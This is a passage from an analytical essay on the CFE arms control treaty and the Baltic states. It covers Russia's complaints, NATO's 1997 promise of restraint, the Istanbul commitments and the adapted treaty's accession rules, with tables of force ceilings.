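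Zagorsky (Загорский), a professor at the Russian Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, made a better version of the complaint. He wrote that the forces of the Baltic states and Slovenia were small enough to ignore, but that agreement was needed on how many foreign forces these countries could host.

The claim that Russia was under limits was legally true until 12 December 2007, when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It is less clear how much the limits constrained Russia in practice. In August 2007 the Russian analyst Aleksandr Khramchikhin argued in a Moscow military weekly that Russia could hardly complain of constraints when it was not using its full allowance. Lachowski, who summarises the article, notes that it went against mainstream opinion in Russia.

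Baluyevsky inadvertently gave this argument some support when he told the upper house of parliament that the suspension would require no significant change to the armed forces' development programmes up to 2016 and 2020. Wilcox infers that the General Staff had already planned on being free of the treaty. Alternatively, the treaty's ceilings may have been too high to constrain these programmes.

The two sides were less unequal than Ivanov's phrase suggests, whether the comparison uses the forces they had or those they might deploy in future. Russia had unused room under its ceiling, though its defenders could fairly argue that this matters little because it might one day need more forces in the north-west. NATO's freedom in the Baltic states was also unused, so a comparison should not set NATO's possible future forces against Russia's current ones.

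Russia's strongest argument was that capability matters more than intention. The CFE Treaty rested on the same idea, since its negotiators counted tanks without asking what each government planned to do with them. At the May 2007 meeting, the German delegate objected that Russia and NATO were not enemies and that talk of restoring a balance of forces was out of date. But if Europe no longer needed a balance, it is unclear why it still needed ceilings on Russian tanks near Estonia.

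A better objection is that NATO's legal right to put a thousand tanks in Estonia did not threaten Russia until NATO shipped them there with crews, fuel and ammunition. The danger of the gap therefore depended on how quickly NATO could fill it and how much warning Russia would get. Antonov's six circumstances include no estimate of either.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that the treaty harmed Russia, because the alternative was no treaty, rather than one that covered the Baltic states. Without the treaty, NATO would have faced no limits in Poland and Germany either. Khramchikhin made roughly this point when he estimated that NATO had two to three times Russia's strength in Europe and could raise this to 10 or 15 times without the treaty if it wished.

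The premises show only that the treaty was worse for Russia than one that included the Baltic states would have been. To show harm, Russia would have had to argue that its burdens under the treaty outweighed the limits and inspections that 22 NATO members accepted. Baluyevsky complained about the burdens, including 46 inspections a year by NATO states on Russian soil, but most of them were unrelated to the Baltic states.

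### Did enlargement take NATO over its ceilings?

Russia's other complaint was about countries inside the treaty. It argued that when Bulgaria, Romania and the other former Warsaw Pact states joined NATO, their weapons began to count toward the western group's limits, and that NATO then exceeded those limits.

Ulyanov gave figures for the flank zone at the May 2007 meeting. The table compares them with the treaty's flank ceilings for active units, assuming those were the limits he meant.

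| Category | Ceiling for each group | Excess that Russia alleged | Total this implies | Excess as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 4,700 | 1,254 | 5,954 | 26.7% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 5,900 | 2,691 | 8,591 | 45.6% |
| Artillery | 6,000 | 1,590 | 7,590 | 26.5% |
| All three | 16,600 | 5,535 | 22,135 | 33.3% |

By Russia's way of counting, NATO exceeded the flank zone limit by a third. None of the excess can have been in the Baltic states, because their territory was outside the treaty's area.

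Russia also claimed that NATO had exceeded its limits for the whole area of application, but the Foreign Ministry gave no figures for this in its July statement. That claim is more doubtful, at least for weapons that NATO's members actually held. Загорский writes that practically all the parties had cut their forces much further than the treaty required.

NATO members disputed the way Russia had grouped the countries more than they disputed the sum. The Bulgarian delegate agreed that his country's equipment would not fit under the western ceilings, but denied that joining NATO had moved Bulgaria into the western group. The American diplomats added in their cable that such a change would have required an amendment.

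The treaty's ceilings applied to two listed groups of states, and NATO's enlargement did not change the lists. The wording gave Russia some basis for arguing otherwise, because it describes the western group as the parties that "signed or acceded to" the Brussels or Washington treaty, and Bulgaria had acceded to the Washington treaty in 2004. But Bulgaria is not among the sixteen countries listed after that description. The treaty names it in the eastern group, whose description it still fitted because it had signed the Warsaw Treaty.

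Ulyanov more or less conceded this later in the same meeting. He said that Bulgaria and Romania might appear in the eastern group, but their capabilities belonged to NATO. This is a reasonable complaint about an outdated treaty, but the situation he described does not breach it.

Moving the six countries would have created a new imbalance. Russia's timetable would have lowered the western limits without a matching cut for the eastern group, even though that group would have shrunk to eight former Soviet republics. The Bulgarian delegate asked whether Russia meant to take over Bulgaria's share of the eastern allowance and use it in the flank zone.

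The planned American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania raised a similar problem. The United States argued that the treaty let members of one group station forces in the other group's territory if the host agreed and the group ceilings were not exceeded. Загорский thought the flank limits made this awkward whichever group's allowance the American equipment used, but that falling force levels among NATO's southern members could solve the problem. The adapted treaty could also solve it, because it abolished the groups. Ulyanov himself said that NATO would not violate the adapted treaty.

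### Putin's remark about the missing signatures

On 25 July 2007 Putin defended the suspension by saying that the Baltic states and some Balkan countries "have not signed the amended treaty at all", according to RFE/RL (2007). This was true, but it gave the impression that they had refused to sign, when the adapted treaty was not yet open to them. Lithuania's defence minister had pointed this out in August 2002.

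Putin's officials knew the Baltic position. At the May meeting, the Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian delegates had all repeated that they would join the adapted treaty as soon as it was in force, and that it was hard to see what more they could do. Ulyanov dismissed the idea that they were serious. He may have been right, but Russia could not test their sincerity while the treaty was closed to them. Putin could more fairly have blamed the NATO governments that were withholding ratification, as he did on other occasions.

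He had created a similar difficulty in April, when he proposed suspending Russia's obligations until "all NATO members without exception" ratified and observed the adapted treaty. Four of NATO's 26 members could not do so until the others had brought it into force.

Putin also joked in July that the old treaty still treated the three countries as the Soviet Baltic Military District, and asked whether he should appoint someone in his audience to command it. The 1990 text does name that district, but the reference had been out of date since October 1991.

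### From limits on the Baltic states to the removal of allied forces

Between 2002 and 2007 Russia asked for the Baltic states to come under the CFE Treaty's rules. In doing so, it accepted that the three countries were or would be NATO members and might host some allied forces.

In December 2021, as it massed troops near Ukraine, Russia went much further in its demands and published two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO. *Rosyjskie propozycje porozumień z USA i NATO w sprawie bezpieczeństwa w Europie* (koziej.pl, 2022) contains both texts. Under Article 4 of the NATO draft, Russia and the countries that had belonged to NATO on 27 May 1997 would not deploy forces in other European states beyond those already there on that date. Any exception would need the consent of every party, including Russia.

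NATO and Russia had signed their Founding Act on that day in 1997, and NATO then had no troops in the Baltic states. The American, British, Canadian and German forces that were there by 2021 would have had to leave. (On a literal reading Polish troops could have stayed, because Poland joined NATO in 1999.)

Article 4 of the 2021 draft would have stopped Russia from sending additional forces to other countries, but it set no ceiling on Russian forces in Pskov or Kaliningrad, which are Russian territory. The draft also would not have revived the CFE Treaty's detailed inspections. In 2007 Russia had complained that its side of the border had limits while the Baltic side had none. The draft would have reversed this by putting limits on the Baltic side but not on Russia's.

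In the talks on the adapted treaty in the late 1990s, Russia had already sought a ban on allied troops in new member states and a ceiling for NATO as a whole that would not rise when the alliance grew, as Загорский recounts, but it got neither. In May 2007, American diplomats privately asked Ulyanov what he thought Russia really wanted. He named a promise of no new NATO bases, a definition of substantial combat forces, and sympathy for Russia's position on the flanks, but did not mention Baltic accession. Russia may therefore have adopted the demand for coverage as a fallback when it could not keep allied forces out altogether.

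The Duma said in 2004 that new parties must accept extra restrictions, so Russia was seeking more than equal coverage even while ratification still seemed possible. A more generous interpretation is that Russia offered a legal remedy for five years, NATO governments kept the adapted treaty closed to new parties, and Moscow concluded that asking for limits would get it nothing. That explains Russia's loss of interest in the treaty better than its demand for allied troops to leave.

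When Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, it repeated its charge that NATO had circumvented or exceeded the group limits. It also objected to the weapons that older NATO members had stationed in newer ones. In *Sending notes verbales in connection with Russia's denunciation of the Treaty*, Russia's delegate Konstantin Gavrilov (2023) said the "last straw" was the admission of Finland, which bordered the treaty's area without being a party, and the plan to admit Sweden. *A futile gesture* (Rodkiewicz, 2023) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had told the Duma in May that American troops might now appear on the Finnish border. Ivanov had made the same complaint about a much shorter border. But in 2023 Russia did not ask the new members to join the treaty, and Gavrilov said there could be "no illusions" about Russia returning to it.

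Russia's position in late 2026 is vaguer. Yulia Zhdanova heads its delegation to the Vienna talks on military security and arms control. *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil on 5 December, reports her saying that discussing conventional arms control with the West was unfeasible until the root causes of Europe's security crisis had been addressed. She wanted conditions that would allow serious work on new agreements. The report does not identify the root causes or mention any limit for the Baltic states. Lithuania's foreign minister had ruled out a return to the CFE era less than four weeks before the report, so neither government was still asking for the accession that Ivanov had demanded and Lithuania had promised in 2002.

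## NATO's answer: promises of restraint first, legal limits later

NATO governments never argued that the Baltic states should stay out of the CFE regime for good, but they disagreed with Moscow about when the three should join. In NATO's view, they would join the alliance first and the adapted treaty once it opened. In the meantime, Russia could rely on NATO's 1997 promises about where the alliance would not station large forces. A week before the 2004 enlargement, Bill Rammell, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia could not join the existing treaty but would be eligible for the adapted one when it came into force. He added that the allies would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had met its commitments on Georgia and Moldova (Hansard, 2004).

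### Why NATO kept membership and arms control apart

In 2002 Washington held that joining NATO and taking part in the CFE Treaty were separate issues, according to Arms Control Today's *NATO Expands; Members Support Iraqi Disarmament*. The best support for this position is the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security*, which Russia and NATO signed in 1997. Both sides promised to respect every state's "inherent right to choose the means to ensure their own security" and agreed that the Act gave neither of them a "right of veto over the actions of the other". Requiring new members to join the CFE regime first would in practice have given Russia such a veto.

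The allies could also argue that waiting would do Russia little military harm. Pál Dunay, a Hungarian arms control specialist who criticized NATO on other points, wrote in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* (Dunay) that Russia was so much stronger than each Baltic state that it had no military need for them to join. He also had no doubt that they would. In spring 2002, Estonia's prime minister, Siim Kallas, told a NATO meeting that his country "intends to join" once the treaty opened. That July, an Estonian official was less firm, saying the country was "seriously considering" it.

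Russia briefly accepted NATO's order of events. On 22 November 2002, the day after NATO invited the Baltic states to join, the NATO-Russia Council, in which Russia was an equal member, welcomed the intention of countries outside the treaty to request accession "upon its entry into force".

NATO had earlier handled enlargement and the CFE Treaty more closely together. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined the alliance in March 1999, and the CFE parties reached a political understanding on the adapted treaty in the same month. Lachowski describes the two steps as almost simultaneous. Because those three countries were already parties to the CFE Treaty, NATO could run the two processes side by side without giving Russia a say over who joined the alliance. It could not have done this for Estonia, which was not a party to the treaty.

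### What NATO promised in 1997 and 2002

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, promised on 14 March 1997 that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" the alliance would rely on its ability to send reinforcements rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". NATO was then preparing to invite its first members from the former Warsaw Pact. It repeated the promise in the Founding Act ten weeks later.

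The wording of this promise left NATO considerable freedom. "Additional" exempted the forces already in place, and "permanent" arguably exempted units that rotated in and out. "Combat" left out depots and airfields, and NATO stated in the Act that it would need adequate infrastructure for reinforcements. It could send reinforcements to defend against a threat of aggression, support peacekeeping, or take part in exercises. The promise also depended on the security environment, and the Act set no test for deciding when that had changed. Russia's undertaking to "exercise similar restraint" in its own deployments in Europe was at least as vague.

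NATO's promise about nuclear weapons refers expressly to new members, but its sentence on combat forces, in the same part of the Act, does not mention any territory. Dyner, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2018), in *How Russian Violations of the 1997 Founding Act Influence NATO-Russia Relations*, a paper from a Polish foreign policy institute, write that the restriction on combat forces was in practice meant for new members too. It was less obvious whether this included countries that might join years later.

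NATO settled the point on 15 October 2002, five weeks before the Prague summit. Lachowski records that the American delegation, speaking for the alliance in the Joint Consultative Group, assured Russia that the 1997 commitments applied to all current and future members. The promise therefore covered the Baltic states before NATO had invited them. Taken literally, it would also have covered Finland and Sweden when they joined later.

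This was a sensible way to fill the gap, at least in outline, because it addressed the forces that larger allies might bring in, which was the part of Russia's complaint that had some military significance.

### How large is a substantial force?

Russia invoked the promise in early 2003, after the Polish press reported that the United States might move some of its bases from Germany to Poland. A Russian Foreign Ministry spokesman said NATO had ruled this out, and quoted a version of the promise that the alliance had issued in December 1998. Dunay notes that officials soon denied the reports, so nobody had to decide how many American tanks in Poland would have broken the promise.

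NATO never answered that question with a number, but Russia proposed several. In 1998 and 1999, during the talks on the adapted treaty, Russia put the limit at one brigade, usually up to 5,000 soldiers, in each new member state. Dyner and colleagues write that the allies indirectly agreed to this. The United States used a similar test in 2007, when it planned to rotate parts of a brigade based in Germany through Bulgaria and Romania. According to Lachowski, it argued that these deployments were not substantial because they would stay below brigade size.

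Russia then tightened its definition. In 2008 and 2009 it proposed one brigade in total for all the new members. NATO had admitted twelve countries since 1997, so this was roughly a twelfth of what Russia's earlier definition would have allowed.

The full definition appeared in a short draft treaty that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov gave to NATO on 4 December 2009. *The 2009 Lavrov Treaty* (Nassauer, 2016) reproduces the wording. A force would count as substantial if it was as large as a combat brigade, an air wing or a helicopter battalion, or had more than a set number of any one kind of weapon. Russia also proposed to treat any deployment of more than 42 days in a calendar year as permanent, which would have stopped NATO from avoiding the limit by rotating units.

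The table compares the draft's weapon numbers with the adapted treaty's basic temporary deployment, which allows a country to host ground equipment above its territorial ceiling for a time.

| Category | Most that Russia's 2009 draft would have allowed | Basic temporary deployment in the adapted treaty | Draft figure as a share of the treaty figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 41 | 153 | 27% |
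| Armoured combat vehicles | 188 | 241 | 78% |
| Artillery | 90 | 140 | 64% |
| Combat aircraft | 24 | No territorial limit | – |
| Attack helicopters | 24 | No territorial limit | – |

Comparing the percentages understates the difference, because the adapted treaty's allowance applied to each host country, while Dyner and colleagues understand the draft's limit as a total for all the new members. On that reading, Russia was asking NATO to accept a much lower limit than the one in the adapted treaty, which Russia had ratified. The Egmont Institute (2013), a Belgian think tank, called the proposed limits very low.

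The draft would have put the same restriction on Russian forces in other European countries. Like the draft Russia published in 2021, it set no limit on Russian forces in Pskov or Kaliningrad.

Outside experts have mainly tried to work out what the two sides meant in the 1990s. William Alberque did so in a study for the NATO Defense College, and concluded that none of the deployments NATO announced in 2014 and 2016 came near the thresholds. The college's *New Research Division Publication* (2016) summarises his findings. Dyner and colleagues also found that NATO had kept its promise, but they switched between two definitions. They pointed out that NATO's four new battle groups in Poland and the Baltic states, with about 1,000 soldiers each, came to less than one brigade, which satisfied Russia's 2009 definition. But an American armoured brigade was also rotating through the region, and to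 keep it within the limit they counted forces country by country, as Russia had in 1998 and 1999. By the 2009 definition, the two deployments together would almost certainly have been too large.

### Why NATO would not accept a number

The allies did not want to discuss Lavrov's draft. They first responded that the NATO-Russia Council should concentrate on practical cooperation, according to a leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO (*Cablegate*). In late 2010, a source at NATO headquarters told a Russian news agency that the main obstacle was the lack of a clear definition of the forces in question, according to an account relayed by the Atlantic Council. This objection was odd because the draft defined those forces in great detail, and it would have made more sense to call the definition too strict than too vague.

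Nassauer gives better reasons, though he offers some as conjecture. The allies wanted to stay free to invite reinforcements in a crisis. NATO was also discussing whether to extend Eagle Guardian, its plan for the defence of Poland, to the Baltic states, and some members saw Lavrov's proposal as an attempt to prevent this. Others thought that negotiating would help Moscow exploit divisions within NATO. Some objected that agreeing on a definition in the NATO-Russia Council would reduce their leverage over Russia in the dispute about the adapted treaty.

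NATO's best reason for refusing Lavrov's draft was its rule for emergencies. Under the Founding Act, the alliance could reinforce a threatened member on its own judgement. The draft would have required all the parties to consent to any larger deployment, even when one of them was in danger. Russia could then have threatened Estonia and blocked the reinforcements, which no defensive alliance could reasonably accept.

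But this is an argument against the emergency rule, and NATO could have rejected it and still offered a number of its own. One brigade in each new member state would have been an obvious choice, since the Americans already used brigade size as their test. The United States had moved partway toward this in 2008, during talks on a compromise package. Under the US text, the two sides would "consider" a definition, but the Russian negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, wanted them to agree on one, according to the US State Department's *cable 08STATE133417* (2008).

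If NATO had published a number, Russia could have treated it as a permanent ceiling, and the alliance would have found it harder to exceed that number in a crisis without seeming to break its word. But the promise was meant to reassure Russia, and its vagueness undermined that purpose because Russian officials could not tell whether NATO was keeping it. In 2009 a Russian official told American diplomats that Moscow did not know whether the American bases in Bulgaria and Romania held substantial combat forces, but feared that they might in future, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *cable 09MOSCOW3139* (2009).

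### The Istanbul commitments

At the Istanbul summit in November 1999, Russia promised to reduce its heavy weapons in Georgia by the end of 2000, to close two of its bases there by July 2001, and to negotiate with Georgia about two more. It also promised to remove its heavy weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and all its troops by the end of 2002. The war in Chechnya had taken Russia over its flank limits, and NATO at first also made a return to those limits a condition for ratifying the adapted treaty. *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More* (Boese, 2002) reports that the allies accepted in July 2002 that Russia was back within the limits. They still refused to ratify while Russia had forces in Georgia and Moldova that it had promised to withdraw. The adapted treaty required a host country's consent to foreign forces, and Dunay pointed out that if nearly everyone else ratified,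 the pressure would shift from Russia to its two much weaker neighbours. In 2007 Russia still had a base at Gudauta in Georgia, and troops and ammunition in Moldova. Because NATO's condition held up the adapted treaty, it also kept the Baltic states from joining.

Russia called this an "artificial linkage" and argued that the commitments had nothing to do with the CFE Treaty. That was wrong, at least for Georgia, because the CFE parties had attached the Russian-Georgian agreement to the final act of their own conference in Istanbul.

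Dunay made a better case against NATO's policy. He argued that by the end of 2003 Russia had done enough on Chechnya and Moldova that neither was a good reason for delaying ratification. He wanted the allies to start ratifying and keep pressing Russia during the years the process would take. He also suspected that one state, evidently the United States, cared less about enforcing the commitments than about containing Russia.

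Even so, NATO's ratification alone would probably not have let the Baltic states into the treaty. Georgia also had to ratify, and it had warned in 2001 that its parliament would not do so unless Russia kept its Istanbul promises. Moldova took a similar position. Even if NATO had dropped its condition, Russia would still have had to satisfy both countries or pressure them into giving in.

However, NATO's policy was hard to reconcile with its insistence that enlargement and arms control were separate matters. Arms Control Today observed that the alliance's leaders appeared to be telling Moscow at Prague that Baltic participation depended on Russian withdrawals. Russia wanted the treaty's limits to apply to the Baltic states, and NATO was in effect offering this in return for Russia's departure from Georgia and Moldova. This may have been reasonable bargaining, but it meant that a promise designed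 for a short wait had to last as long as Russia kept its troops in those two countries.

### A promise compared with a treaty

Russia's envoy to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said in 2010 that Moscow wanted troop limits to make existing political agreements legally binding, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia seeks to limit new NATO members*. Russia had reason to prefer a treaty because NATO could drop a political promise whenever it decided that the security environment had changed, and CFE inspectors could not check whether NATO was keeping it.

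Dyner and colleagues reply that NATO could not accept any legal constraint on its ability to defend itself. This overstates the case, since NATO members had accepted legal ceilings on their tanks and aircraft in 1990 and were offering to accept more. A stronger argument is that the CFE Treaty's legal force gave little protection once Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in 2007. NATO, by contrast, stationed no combat brigade in the Baltic states in the first twenty years after its promise of restraint.

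Russia had also been content to make political promises about the same region. At Istanbul it pledged restraint in its deployments near the Baltic states (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, 2023), including no significant increase in its ground and air combat forces in Kaliningrad. Nobody defined "significant" either.

Still, a treaty would have given Russia more warning than the promise did, because the CFE Treaty required a party to give the others five months' notice before withdrawing. NATO could have abandoned its promise without notice.

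The allies could answer concerns about inspection by saying that the Baltic states reported their forces and accepted visits under the Vienna Document, and that a foreign tank brigade would be hard to hide in a country as small as Estonia. Russia would very likely have known if one had arrived. But without an agreed number, counting tanks could not settle whether NATO had kept its promise. The missing number was therefore probably a worse defect than the lack of legal force. A political promise of no more than one brigade in each country would have been fairly easy to check, while a binding treaty against "substantial combat forces" would have left the same argument unresolved.

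### What remains of the promise in 2026

The allies did not abandon the promise after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They chose rotating battle groups over permanent bases partly to respect it. In 2018 Dyner and colleagues expected several European allies to keep insisting on this, for fear that dropping the Founding Act would escalate tensions with Russia. Dyner and colleagues argued that even permanent bases would not break the promise, because Russia had destroyed the security environment on which it depended.

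Some American conservatives went further. The Heritage Foundation's *The 1997 NATO–Russia Founding Act Does Not Prohibit Permanent NATO Bases* calls the idea of a ban a misconception. This is correct for a small permanent garrison, which need not be a substantial combat force, but it does not show that the act permits a large one.

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Nikolai Kobrinets of the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the Founding Act was "not working now" and accused NATO of cheating for years, according to Interfax (2022). NATO does not seem to have renounced the Act formally. In February 2026, it "might, officially at any rate, still be in effect", according to *Russia's history myths unmasked* (Lozo, 2026).

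Whatever its official status, the promise no longer seems to restrain the allies. Since 2025 Germany has been building a permanent brigade in Lithuania, which would count as substantial under Lavrov's definition. Lithuania rejects limits on allied forces and Latvia is asking for more forces, so these governments evidently do not feel bound by what NATO said in 1997. The wording gives them good grounds, because NATO promised restraint only in the security environment it could foresee at the time.

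## How a state could have joined the adapted treaty

In its answer to Russia, NATO assumed that the Baltic states could join the adapted treaty once it was in force. The negotiators had written a new Article XVIII to make this possible. No state ever used it, but it would have given the existing parties, including Russia, a large say over a newcomer's armed forces and over how many allied weapons it could host.

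### From request to membership

Any OSCE state with land in Europe between the Atlantic and the Urals could apply, whether or not it belonged to NATO. Dunay put the number of eligible states at 25, but four of the OSCE members outside the CFE Treaty were in Central Asia and so ineligible. That leaves 21, including Sweden and San Marino.

Under the OSCE text of the 1999 agreement, an application would have gone through seven steps:

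1. The applicant sends a written request to the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary. It lists its types of equipment and proposes its own national and territorial ceilings, along with smaller limits inside them, such as the one on equipment in active units.
2. The depositary passes the request to all the parties. Any party can ask for more information, and the applicant can revise its figures.
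3. Within 21 days of that notice, the parties start meeting in the Joint Consultative Group to negotiate the terms. The applicant attends only if they decide to invite it.
4. The parties consider each application individually and "in an expeditious manner", and take any decision by consensus.
5. They write the agreed terms into an Agreement on Accession between themselves and the applicant.
6. Every party confirms to the depositary that it approves this agreement.
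7. The applicant ratifies under its own constitution and deposits a document that accepts the terms. It becomes a party 10 days later.

Only the 21 days and the 10 days were fixed. The negotiations between them could have lasted for years, since "expeditious" is not a deadline. A government that had accepted the terms in Vienna could also have held everything up afterwards by not sending its confirmation. Still, this was easier than amending the 1990 treaty, because the existing parties had only to approve the accession agreement, not ratify it. (Some governments would probably have had to ask their parliaments anyway.)

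Each application would have been considered individually. A dispute about Slovenia, for example, would not have delayed Estonia's entry, but Russia could also have accepted Slovenia and Lithuania while keeping Estonia waiting.

The rule on invitations was less favorable to applicants. An applicant proposed the initial figures, but the parties could have changed them in its absence, and a single party could presumably have blocked its entry. The Baltic governments had seen in 1996 what the parties might agree without them. From 2004 they would at least have had many allies among the parties. According to Dunay, Prime Minister Siim Kallas told NATO in 2002 that Estonia intended to join the treaty and would want to consult the allies on the practical details.

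The treaty left two other matters to the accession agreement. One was how much equipment the joining state had to scrap, and by when. This hardly mattered for the Baltic states, which had almost nothing to scrap, but it could have been a serious issue for a country with a large army, such as Finland.

The other issue was how many armoured infantry fighting vehicles the new party's internal security forces could keep outside the limits. For existing parties, the exemption was the largest of three figures: the number those forces had in November 1990, 5 percent of the state's ceiling on armoured combat vehicles, or 100 vehicles. A flat 100 would have been very generous to a small country. If Estonia had a ceiling of 200 armoured combat vehicles, for instance, its security forces could have held another 100.

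### The ratification lock

None of these steps was possible until the adapted treaty was in force. Article 31 of the 1999 agreement required all 30 states named in its preamble to deposit their ratifications first. Even Iceland and Luxembourg, which had national ceilings of zero in every category, could each have kept Estonia out by not ratifying. An Estonian official correctly said in July 2002 that until the treaty was in force "there is no way to join it".

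Lachowski thought in 2002 that this rule would help Russia, which could withhold ratification to impose conditions on the Baltic states. Russia instead ratified in 2004, and the NATO governments refused to ratify until Russia met its Istanbul commitments. Threatening not to ratify would probably never have helped Russia much, because it wanted the adapted treaty in force more than the allies did.

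The parties had dealt with slow ratification once before by applying the whole 1990 treaty provisionally from July 1992, nearly four months before it entered into force. But the 1999 agreement did not allow for applying the adapted treaty early, and it would have repealed the old protocol on provisional application.

Russia made several proposals for the period before the adapted treaty entered into force. In July 2002, according to Lachowski, Russia's chief delegate in Vienna, Vladislav Chernov, wanted the Baltic states to show restraint until then in acquiring weapons and hosting foreign troops. They would in effect have acted somewhat like parties while still unable to join.

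At the 2006 review conference, Russia proposed that the parties apply the adapted treaty provisionally from 1 October and bring it into force before the end of 2007, the Arms Control Association reports. Under the plan, they would also "discuss the possibility of accession of new participants", as quoted by the Jamestown Foundation. The proposal failed, according to SIPRI's chronology of the treaty.

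The Jamestown Foundation saw the 2006 plan as a way to get the treaty ratified without Russia completing its withdrawals. The plan would have weakened NATO's leverage on Russia to withdraw from Georgia and Moldova. But it might also have started the talks on Baltic ceilings that Russia had been requesting since 2002, so both motives may have been behind it.

Provisional application probably could not have made Estonia a full party. The parties could perhaps have agreed to carry out the early steps of Article XVIII, but Estonia could not have acceded until the treaty was in force. At best, it would have had negotiated ceilings that it could observe voluntarily while it waited. These would have had some value to Russia, which was complaining about the lack of any numerical limit.

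In June 2007 Russia wanted the Baltic states to sign the adapted treaty even if it was only "temporarily valid", according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. This seems to conflict with Russia's own timetable, under which they would accede four months before provisional application was due to begin. Russia may have meant them to join the old treaty first, or it may not have worked out the details.

The United States responded later that year with a plan for all the NATO countries to ratify the treaty quickly and for it to enter into force by summer 2008, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *"Action for Action" on the CFE Treaty*. In a 2008 statement, NATO supported accession by new states once the treaty was in force. The American plan might have let the Baltic states apply sooner, but only by the normal route.

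The Baltic governments could have published their planned arms ceilings without waiting for any other state. Dunay wanted future applicants to decide in advance how large an arsenal they intended to have, and thought it important to know how their national and territorial ceilings would relate to each other. Published figures would not have been legally binding, but they would have made the promise to join more believable and given Russia something to dispute besides the Baltic states' sincerity.

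### The consensus lock

Even if all 30 states had ratified the adapted treaty, any one of them could have refused an applicant. Dunay therefore wrote that the treaty opened the door fully "only in a theoretical sense". He cited Turkey's use of a similar rule to keep Cyprus out of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members make observation flights over one another's territory.

But Dunay did not expect many vetoes of applicants to the CFE Treaty. Turkey took no particular risk by keeping a country out of Open Skies, whereas a country left out of the CFE Treaty could build up its forces without limit. A government therefore had more reason to admit a neighbour the more it feared that neighbour's army. He expected the parties to argue about an applicant's ceilings rather than about whether to admit it.

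This argument is persuasive about outright refusal but less reassuring about delay and hard bargaining. Those would have been Russia's strongest tactics if the Baltic states had needed to join the treaty before NATO.

After March 2004, failed talks would have left Estonia in NATO with no limit on the forces in its territory. Russia could still have asked for a lot, and the Duma had already said that newcomers should accept additional commitments, but Estonia could have declined and lost little. Russia's veto gave it much less leverage once the Baltic states were in NATO, which helps explain why both sides cared so much about the order of events.

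Belarus, which borders Latvia and Lithuania, had a veto, as did Russia. Lachowski thought President Alexander Lukashenko's policies were too erratic to predict how he would respond, and expected Russia to use its influence in Minsk.

The Baltic states would also have gained some power over Russia's tank ceiling by joining. The adapted treaty allowed Russia to raise its national ceiling by at most 150 tanks in five years, and only if another party lowered its own. A larger increase needed the consent of every other party, so Estonia alone could have blocked it as a member.

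### What the ceilings might have been

In a 2001 study for the Danish Institute of International Affairs, K. Bolving proposed ceilings for the three Baltic states based on "military sufficiency", or roughly what each would need to defend itself. The first two rows of the table give Bolving's tank ceilings, as reproduced by Lachowski. The other two add the extra tanks that the adapted treaty let a country host temporarily: no more than 153 in the flank zone, and up to 459 elsewhere in exceptional circumstances.

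| Tanks | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 150 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
| Territorial ceiling | 200 | 200 | 250 | 650 |
| Territorial ceiling plus flank allowance | 353 | 353 | 403 | 1,109 |
| Territorial ceiling plus exceptional allowance | 659 | 659 | 709 | 2,027 |

If the three states had joined on ordinary terms with these ceilings, NATO could lawfully have had 2,027 tanks there in a crisis, more than Poland's territorial ceiling of 1,730. If all three had been given flank status, the maximum would have been 1,109. Lachowski suggested that flank status might be possible for at least Estonia and Latvia. If only those two had received it, the maximum would have been 1,415. At the start of 2002, the three countries had reported three tanks between them, all Latvian.

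The same calculation gives 2,969 armoured combat vehicles and 2,560 artillery pieces on ordinary terms, or 1,523 and 1,720 with flank status. Accession would therefore have set legal limits far above the amount of equipment in the region. Even the lower tank figure was not much below the 1,300 tanks that Russia could keep in its own flank area, which covered most of the Leningrad military district and part of the North Caucasus.

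NATO could not have gone up to 2,027 tanks without the other parties knowing. For any deployment more than 153 tanks above a territorial ceiling, the depositary had to call a conference of all the parties within seven days of the notification, and the host and the sending state had to explain the deployment. They also had to update the other parties every two months. But the conference could not order the tanks out, and Article VII did not define "exceptional circumstances" or limit how long a temporary deployment could last.

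Bolving's ordinary ceilings were also high. With only three tanks of their own, the Baltic states could have hosted 647 allied tanks indefinitely without using the temporary allowances. That is more than four brigades by Lachowski's measure of 153 tanks per brigade. Russia's definition of 1998 and 1999, one brigade in each new member state, would have allowed about 459 tanks across the three. The legal limit would have been looser than NATO's political promise as Russia then understood it.

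An applicant had good reason to ask for ceilings above its actual holdings. After joining, it could raise a ceiling only if another party lowered one, so it might never get back any room it gave up at the start. The existing parties had been just as cautious, and by Lachowski's figures their combined ceilings under the adapted treaty exceeded their January 2002 holdings by about 29,000 weapons. He also assumed that the allies would help the Baltic states fill their allowances after accession. If they did, the region might well have had more tanks than before.

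So Russia would have gained mainly information and warning, through yearly data on all the heavy weapons in the three countries, visits there by its own inspectors, and a conference when a deployment grew large. Those were real benefits, and the Vienna Document provided weaker versions of some of them. But Russian officials usually spoke as if accession would keep NATO's forces small, and on these figures it would not have.

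Bolving's numbers were one scholar's proposal, and Russia would surely have bargained for lower ones. The accession agreement could also have set a smaller temporary allowance or none, as with Russia's own limit on armoured combat vehicles in the flank area. In 2007 Russia apparently wanted either to abolish the flank ceilings on its forces or to bring the Baltic states into a northern flank zone on both sides of the border, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty*. Under Bolving's ceilings, putting the three states in the zone would have cut the maximum by 918 tanks.

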